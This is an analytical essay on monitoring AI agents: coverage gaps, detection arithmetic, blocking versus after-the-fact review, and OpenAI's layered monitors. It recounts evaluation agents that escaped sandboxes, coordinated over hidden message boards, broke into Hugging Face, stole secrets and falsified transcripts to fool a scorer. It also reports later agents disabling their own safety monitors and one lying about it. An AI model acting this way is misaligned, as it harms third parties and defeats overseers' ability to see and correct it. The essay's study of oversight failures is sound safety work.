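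In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) examined the system as it stood up to 21 July on behalf of the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. They estimated that the monitors could cover only about 75% to 94% of the internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. OpenAI's 99.9% figure was for coding traffic four months earlier, so the two figures don't necessarily contradict each other.

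A further reply to McCann is that a supervisor usually doesn't have to see everything. Most of an agent's actions are harmless, and one visible step can expose a whole trajectory. When the long-running model worked around the safety check, its intention was clear from its chain of thought, so a monitor that missed some of the steps could still have understood what the rest were for. Suppose a harmful plan involves m revealing steps, the monitor sees each with probability c, and it recognises a step that it sees with probability q. If these chances are independent, the probability of detecting the plan is

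1 − (1 − cq)ᵐ.

With 99% coverage and a monitor that recognises only 30% of revealing steps, the probability of detection is 30% for one step, 83% for five and 97% for ten. Reducing coverage to 50% lowers the ten-step figure only to 80%. Here the compounding helps the supervisor. But this formula also relies on a doubtful assumption of independence, because a monitor that doesn't regard a certain behaviour as a problem may overlook all ten steps. It also doesn't measure how early the detection comes.

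McCann's argument is strongest for a harmful act that takes a single step, leaves no other trace and can't be reversed. Even then, the chance of missing the act is 1% and doesn't grow with the number of harmless actions around it, though it does grow if the agent tries repeatedly. Suppose a check blocks each attempt with 99% probability and keeps no record of earlier ones. An agent that makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through. A trajectory monitor gains evidence from each blocked attempt, and if it pauses the session after the third, the chance falls to 3%.

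McCann proposes separating an agent's computing from its acting. The agent's programs could only submit requests, and a single gate would carry out or refuse each one, so no action could bypass it. This would close the coverage gap for actions but would require rebuilding most existing agent software. It would not by itself solve the problem that OpenAI described in July, in which every step passed the check applied to it. McCann acknowledges that such a gate enforces whatever policy it has, good or bad. A policy that evaluates each request separately would still approve a harmful sequence of individually acceptable requests. But the gate would also record every request, and a trajectory monitor could use that record.

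### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

Unlike a later review, blocking an action prevents the harm, but it has to happen quickly, often with less evidence, and a mistaken block stops legitimate work. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, whose authors include staff of OpenAI and Microsoft, gives three considerations for deciding how much real-time control an agent needs: the stakes of its actions, whether they can be reversed, and what its design allows it to do. Payments, deletions and sent messages are hard or impossible to take back, while work in a test environment is usually easy to undo. An agent also needs more control if it can choose its own tools or carry memories between sessions. A coding agent inside an AI company can need more control on all three grounds.

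The long-running model's public posting is an example of an irreversible action. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results, but other people working on the benchmark had already seen them, and six later record-setting entries cited the withdrawn post. One came from another company's model, Claude Opus 4.7, which had found the post during its own attempt. The disclosure did little obvious damage, but a review half an hour after the session would have been too late to prevent it.

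Reversibility affects how certain a supervisor should be before it blocks something. Suppose that stopping an agent needlessly costs $20 in lost time and that a harmful action does $10,000 of damage, of which a later review can undo a share u. If the action is harmful with probability p, blocking it is worthwhile when

p × 10,000 × (1 − u) > (1 − p) × 20.

If the action would publish a confidential file, u is close to 0 and the supervisor should block it at any probability above 0.2%. If it would delete a file that has a backup, u may be 0.99, and the supervisor should block it only if the probability is above 17%. The longer a session runs without a check, the fewer of its actions can still be reversed, because a backup may expire or other work may come to depend on the mistake before the review.

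False interruptions add up over a task, as McCann describes for gaps. If a check wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, a session with 200 of them has an 87% chance of at least one needless stop. At 0.1%, the chance is 18%. A rate that seems low for a single action can therefore make a long-running agent almost unusable, or lead its users to approve everything.

Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost as much as running the agents. Monitoring also adds delay, which depends on the kind of check. McCann calculates that a 10-millisecond check on each action adds 10 seconds to a task of 1,000 actions. A language model that took 5 seconds per action would add 83 minutes, and more if it reread the whole history each time. Simple rules are therefore better suited to checking every action before it runs, while a model that reads trajectories is easier to use at intervals or at the end.

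| | Blocking each action | Pausing during the session | Review after the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest wait before a check | None | One interval between checks | The whole session and the wait for review |
| Evidence | The action, and as much history as there is time to read | The trajectory so far | The complete trajectory and its result |
| Cost of a false alarm | The agent loses a step, perhaps many times | The session waits for a person | A reviewer loses some time |
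| Most useful for | Publishing, payments and deletions | Repeated attempts to pass a limit | Reversible mistakes and patterns across sessions |

A company can combine all three. Partnership on AI recommends layers of control before actions, during execution and across steps, because none of them catches every failure. The supervisor can also hold an irreversible action until a slower check finishes, which a driving shield can't do because traffic keeps moving. Shah and Kathrotia cite research in which holding external actions in a buffer for validation reduced irreversible mistakes. A coding agent could keep editing and testing its code while its request to publish waits for a review of the trajectory.

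### Changes since October 2026

OpenAI has since begun reviewing its agents' actions sooner after they happen. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a four-layer system that starts with probes of the model's activations that use little compute. Internal Codex traffic and the training runs of the strongest models skip the probes and go directly to a reviewing model, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. If this model flags something, an investigating agent reads more of the history and can run code to examine the evidence. For sensitive work, a further layer compares the agent's record with network logs and other data from outside the conversation.

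The reviewing model checks the agent's work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises earlier work to free up space in its context. Diario TI reports that the reviewer has the same context as the agent had when it acted, so without the second check it would lose any details that the summary omits. The investigating agent can go back to the earlier transcripts.

OpenAI is also moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, which would cap the delay however long the task runs. High-priority alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes, so a person might learn of a serious action within about 45 minutes, plus the time the models need for their review. Under the March system, an action in an eight-hour session could go unreviewed for 8.5 hours. Some critical alerts also pause the work automatically.

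In September, a model reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment during a training run. NDTV Profit reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The isolation had already failed by then, and OpenAI needed far longer to fix it. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models for 11 days.

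The claimed coverage has grown too. The Tribune reports that it now includes all internal Codex traffic and every evaluation and reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest. It also includes most workloads for other models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. Outside customers get a more limited version, which can pause some conversations and give the user information to review but doesn't routinely pass flagged cases to OpenAI's staff.

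OpenAI deliberately keeps its monitors' verdicts out of training rewards. When a monitor flags a training sample, such as one attempt at a task, the sample keeps its reward and stays in the training data. Removing the reward would train the model on the monitor's verdicts, which could teach it to hide misconduct, much as in the analysis by Lang and colleagues. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has already seen agents continue to exploit rewards without mentioning this in their chain of thought. However, a model that earns its reward by cheating also keeps it, so training may reinforce the cheating unless someone corrects the task or its scoring.

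OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, lists monitoring as one of several safeguards, alongside sandboxes, work on the models' alignment and measures that block actions.

Chains of thought may nevertheless become less informative to the monitors as models improve. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, examines how well models can reason without writing their reasoning down, and how well they can control what they write. Better base models and some changes in architecture improve the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase the second. Both are imperfect measures, but together they suggest such a decline. When the long-running model got around the safety check, it was the chain of thought that revealed the purpose of the separate steps. Network logs don't depend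 on what a model writes, but they only show what the agent did, so a supervisor would have to infer the reason from the sequence of actions.

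## The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running in the cybersecurity evaluations from which its agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI stored the agents' reasoning and actions throughout, and its security staff received several warnings. The company had access to most of the evidence weeks before anyone stopped the agents.

The evaluation, ExploitGym, tests hacking skill. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must exploit it to extract a hidden piece of data called the flag. According to the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards switched off to measure the full extent of its models' abilities. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct internet access, but all could install software from a shared internal service called Artifactory.

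METR and Redwood Research staff investigated the agents' behaviour separately. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of these agents had impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's own tests, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Stuck agents looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

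### Who knew what, and when

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's report. Wijk and colleagues are the source for Hugging Face locking the agents out.

| Date | Evidence | Who had it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using a message board on Artifactory, and agents were reaching the internet against the rules | An internal OpenAI team | OpenAI's report describes no response |
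| 27 June | A security tool detected a scan of the internal network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board | OpenAI's on-call staff | They advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent traffic made Artifactory fail. Responders found that someone had gained administrator rights over it | OpenAI's incident responders | They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it with tighter restrictions |
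| 7 July | The leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the message board or its significance | Staff who had seen it earlier | OpenAI restarted the evaluations |
| 8–10 July | Agents reached the internet again, set up new message boards and shared working Hugging Face credentials | Nobody, although OpenAI was storing the records | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face, from its own security data | It locked the remaining agents out on 13 July |
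| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | The public | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts | OpenAI's security staff | They began stopping ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Both companies had traces of the same credentials and the same outside account | OpenAI and Hugging Face together | OpenAI attributed the attack to its agents and blocked ExploitGym entirely |

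The last row is a case of distributed knowledge. OpenAI's responders had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. During its own investigation, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the same account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory. By comparing these facts, the companies connected the two investigations within a day. They had been in contact about the same intrusion three days earlier without making the connection.

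OpenAI might have taken even longer without the alert of 19 July. That alert concerned other agents that were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, activity that OpenAI describes as separate from the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI found the credentials while investigating the alert.

Hugging Face found the intrusion sooner, with much less information about the agents. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) already described an intrusion that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out from start to finish. SecurityBrief UK reports that Hugging Face's detection system uses a language model to sort security signals, and that correlating those signals revealed the break-in. The attack consisted of many thousands of small actions from a large number of short-lived sandboxes. Hugging Face's analysis agents then reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. None of this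 required access to the attackers' reasoning, but Hugging Face could see the attack only once it had begun.

### Observation delay and response delay

The dates allow separate estimates of how long OpenAI took to receive evidence and how long it took to act. Times are in UTC.

| Event | OpenAI receives evidence | Observation delay | First effective step | Response delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First message on the board, 12 May | Around 26 May | About 2 weeks | OpenAI takes Artifactory offline, 5 July | About 40 days |
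| Agents gain administrator rights, 26 June at 20:15 | Alert about a network scan, 27 June | 4 to 28 hours | OpenAI takes Artifactory offline, 5 July | About 8 days |
| Agents reach the internet again, 8 July at 00:06 | Alert about internal accounts, 19 July at 12:03 | 11.5 days | OpenAI begins stopping the runs, 19 July at 17:37 | 5.5 hours |
| Agents first extract data from Hugging Face, 11 July at 04:38 | Matching evidence, 20 July | About 9 days | None possible, because the attack had ended | Not applicable |

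In May and June, most of the delay came after the evidence had arrived, so a faster monitor would have made little difference. In July, most of the delay came before the alert. OpenAI acted within hours of the alert, which came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

The second row slightly understates the observation delay, because the alert of 27 June was about the scan and not the administrator rights. Staff discovered only on 5 July that the agents had gained those rights nine days earlier. Staff then had a rebuilt service running in about five and a half hours.

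In the few hours between the alert and the first shutdowns on 19 July, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's secure storage and took control of a machine outside their sandbox.

OpenAI had more time before the attack on Hugging Face. The agents reached the internet 76.5 hours before they first extracted Hugging Face's data, so a supervisor could have prevented the theft if its observation and response delays had totaled less than three days.

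Only the sum of the two delays is known for Hugging Face, which locked the agents out on 13 July, 43 to 67 hours after the first extraction. The lockout may have contributed less to ending the attack than these figures suggest, because many agents, including all the main coordinators, had already stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish.

The 40-day delay after the observation in May did more damage than an ordinary delay because it also affected training. OpenAI says that the agents that started the new board in July came from a model it had trained while the earlier board and the route to the internet were open. Agents sometimes received rewards for work done through such unintended channels. In one of the training runs behind this model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing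 data with other agents, increased sharply. As in Lang and colleagues' analysis of training on partial observations, behaviour that the supervisor failed to penalise could grow. The model kept what it had learned even after Artifactory was rebuilt and the messages were removed.

### What one record showed and what only the group's records showed

Wijk and colleagues give many examples of agents writing openly about what they were doing, which does not fit Chetan Arora's account that none of the roughly 700 agents looked suspicious individually. One agent noted in its chain of thought that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope" but decided to continue because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. Wijk and colleagues also searched all their transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human to the misconduct. They found between three and six,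 and none of them alerted a human.

A monitor reading one such trajectory would have had strong grounds to raise an alarm, but would not have known how large the problem was. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack. Participation spread quickly. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in.

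The division of labour is also visible only when several records are read together. One agent asked the others for Hugging Face credentials, and another found some and posted them. The second agent later found a way to extract data, a third reproduced it and shared the method, and hundreds more then switched to the attack. The agent that handed out the most work before the attack sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work from it, directly or through other agents.

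A supervisor would have needed this information to disrupt the group. Stopping one of the nine agents would have removed one worker, while stopping the coordinator might have left many without instructions. Closing the board would have affected all the agents.

Comparing records can also reveal unusual events that look ordinary in any single record. On 9 July, seven agents stopped running within five minutes. Any one of these stops could have been a routine crash, but no other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours had more than four stops. Around that time, another agent warned the group to abandon a risky experiment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that the seven agents had disabled themselves by trying the experiment, but did not have time to confirm this.

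The investigators themselves missed important facts when they had only part of the data. At first, Wijk and colleagues had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI estimated that these contained about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators could not tell from them how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts of agents that had used the board, including some the investigators already had. With these, they could match messages to their writers and readers, and they discovered the large joint projects. They also learned that some agents had falsified parts of their records. The additional transcripts were not the only reason for this progress, because the investigators also had two more days and ran a new search specifically for tampering.

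### Missing coverage, scattered knowledge and ignored warnings

All the alerts in OpenAI's timeline came from tools that monitored its networks and services. They detected side effects of the agents' work, such as a scan, an outage and unusual account activity. OpenAI says it had concentrated its chain-of-thought monitoring on internal coding rather than research workloads, so its security tools could show that something was wrong but not what the agents were trying to do. ExploitGym agents are supposed to probe software for weaknesses, which makes a network scan by one of them less alarming than a scan by another kind of agent.

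OpenAI's staff collectively knew more than the people making the decisions. A team had seen the message board in May, and responders had found it again in June. OpenAI says neither the board's existence nor the significance of the communication was clear to the leaders responsible for incident response in early July. They knew about a compromised service and fixed it. If they had also known that agents had used it as a meeting place since May, they would have had reason to ask whether agents would look for another. The agents found another on 8 July, the day after the restart.

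OpenAI could have acted on the alert of 27 June with the data and software it already had. The responders had connected the scan to the right evaluation and had seen the board, but the on-call staff judged that the run could continue. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, but its report does not explain the staff's reasoning. Stopping that run might not have prevented the July attack, which used a different flaw in Artifactory, but it would have given OpenAI a chance to examine the communication before starting tens of thousands of new agents.

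### Records that the agents had falsified

Wijk and colleagues found clear falsification in at least 96 of their roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, where the recorded command or its result did not match what had happened. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to recognise. The agents wanted to convince a scorer that they had obtained their flags in the permitted way. They wrongly assumed the scorer would read their transcripts, and wrote very little about deceiving people.

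These false entries add noise to what a supervisor sees, but unlike random errors, an agent's falsifications will target the steps most likely to affect the verdict. Even if only one step in a thousand is false, a monitor can reach the wrong conclusion if that step is the one supposedly showing an honest solution.

The agents did not try to falsify their chains of thought, and the preparations for the tests remained visible in the transcripts. A monitor that read this reasoning could use it to check the commands and results, which could have been misleading on their own. This agrees with Mahran's result that controlling one channel hides only the distinctions that no other channel reveals.

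The 7% figure is probably too low. The search missed some cases the investigators already knew about, including one by the agent that had started the main board. Extensive, successful falsification might also leave nothing to find.

OpenAI's report seems to contradict these findings. It says that none of the observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that OpenAI's graders or monitors see. Both could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different log from the transcripts it gave the investigators, or if OpenAI was referring only to attempts during training. Neither report resolves the discrepancy, and Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report when they published theirs.

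The board and the transcripts were stored separately, so the investigators could check some of the records against each other. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found the exact action for 93 messages, the likely author for six more, and nothing for one. They can therefore be reasonably confident that their transcripts included the agents behind at least 95% of the board's messages. Some activity was missing from those transcripts, partly because sandboxes had reset, so they estimate that they had a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board.

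### What the outside investigators could examine

The three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days, in three visits between 30 July and 16 August. Their agreed scope covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. This excluded the first message boards in May and the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. They also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation of the incident or its plans to prevent another. The account of what OpenAI's staff knew and decided therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

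OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, and it limited verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment. They say they worried that a report like theirs could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their judgements in drafting it, but they stand by their conclusions.

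Three people could not read so much material, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The same model had taken part in the attack. Its analysis once left out a large amount of data and once reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One summary did not make clear that an agent was being deceptive when it used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless description. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lies but are not confident that they would have noticed them.

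These problems affect some findings more than others. The investigators could check the number of messages and their authors against the stored records. The findings about the agents' motives depend more on the model's interpretation. The model classified 97 of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack as wanting information about the scorer, and the investigators did not have time to review those classifications in detail.

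### Would OpenAI's production safeguards have detected the attack?

OpenAI claims that the safeguards in its products would have recognised the incident as unsafe. Its evidence concerns three different safeguards.

One is a set of classifiers that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity requests. OpenAI says they would have flagged the high-risk answers in ExploitGym. But ExploitGym asks for working attacks, so they would presumably also have flagged agents that did the task as intended. The classifiers could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by blocking the whole evaluation, but their flags would not have distinguished an agent attacking its assigned program from one attacking another company. Wijk and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they did not test this.

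Another safeguard is the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI supplies with Codex. In preliminary experiments, using these instead of the simpler research set-up could reduce attacks on systems outside the task by more than 99%, which is evidence of prevention rather than detection.

The third, called auto-review, comes closest to supporting the claim. Before actions that need special permission run, a second model checks them and either blocks risky ones or asks the user. OpenAI applied it to records of agents from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary too, and does not say how many records it used, how it chose them or how often the reviewer flagged harmless actions.

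A recorded run also can't show what an agent would have done after a block. The long-running model that OpenAI withdrew earlier had responded to a blocked attempt by finding a series of steps that the check accepted. If agents share discoveries, one successful attempt can let them all through. Even if a check stops 99% of attempts, at least one of 700 agents trying independently will almost certainly succeed. The same check would work much better as an alarm, because a supervisor that counted blocked attempts across all the agents would notice the attack almost at once. Whether this prevented any harm would depend on how quickly someone shut down the evaluation.

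In August, OpenAI said that its new chain-of-thought monitoring, which it expanded after the incident, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It later tested this claim by replaying the recorded activity. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and over 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

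These figures seem to measure from an escape on 9 July. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents reached the internet earlier, just after midnight on 8 July, more than three days before the breach, and began exchanging messages later that day. An alert 30 hours before the breach would still have left ample time to act. But it would have come almost two days after the first unauthorised internet access, so the full observation delay would have been much longer than 30 minutes.

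Like OpenAI's earlier replays, this one benefited from hindsight. OpenAI had studied the incident for weeks and says this improved its ability to find the kinds of behaviour involved. The replay also could not measure false alarms in harmless work. A monitor that wrongly flagged 0.5% of 20,000 honest agents would raise 100 false alarms, which would take staff 50 hours to rule out at half an hour each. Finally, the replay ends with the alert, so it does not test how staff would respond, and in June OpenAI had not stopped the run after a correct alert.

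### Wider monitoring and what happened next

OpenAI plans to extend chain-of-thought monitoring to every workload in which a model has access to tools. Severe alerts go at any hour to staff who may end the experiment. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers, and it intends to specify which teams must respond to such incidents and who makes the decisions. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* reports that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

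The new rule treats uncertainty about a severe alert as a reason to pause a run, which matters as much as the wider coverage. In June, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The rule would have helped then only if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe, and a network scan during a hacking test might not have qualified.

The September breach, in which an agent in training reached an outside chatbot, tested the new arrangements. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that a person was reviewing the alert within 20 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. Observation was much faster than in July, but the response still took several times the 30 minutes allowed for ruling out a false alarm. OpenAI has since reviewed its procedures for stopping runs.

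It also found similar cases that not all the monitors had graded as severely as expected. Some alerts were easy to misread. When an agent did not get the information it was looking for, this was taken as a sign that it had not reached the outside world, even though its requests had left the sandbox. A supervisor that infers a breach from an agent's success will miss breaches by agents that fail.

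Problems also continued to turn up in older records. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian health-services portal, including some private files. Mediafax reports that OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, and told the Australian government 30 days after that. The authorities said the agent had not accessed anyone's personal data.

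In October, agents reduced the monitoring coverage themselves. One, which had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off safety alerts for the security team while fixing a testing system. Three days later, another removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer it had not. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) also reports that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring off. OpenAI has not determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tend to avoid monitoring. Either way, when a monitor receives nothing from an agent, OpenAI can't tell from the monitor alone whether the agent is idle or unmonitored. To find unmonitored agents, OpenAI would need a separate count of running agents, which the agents can't change.
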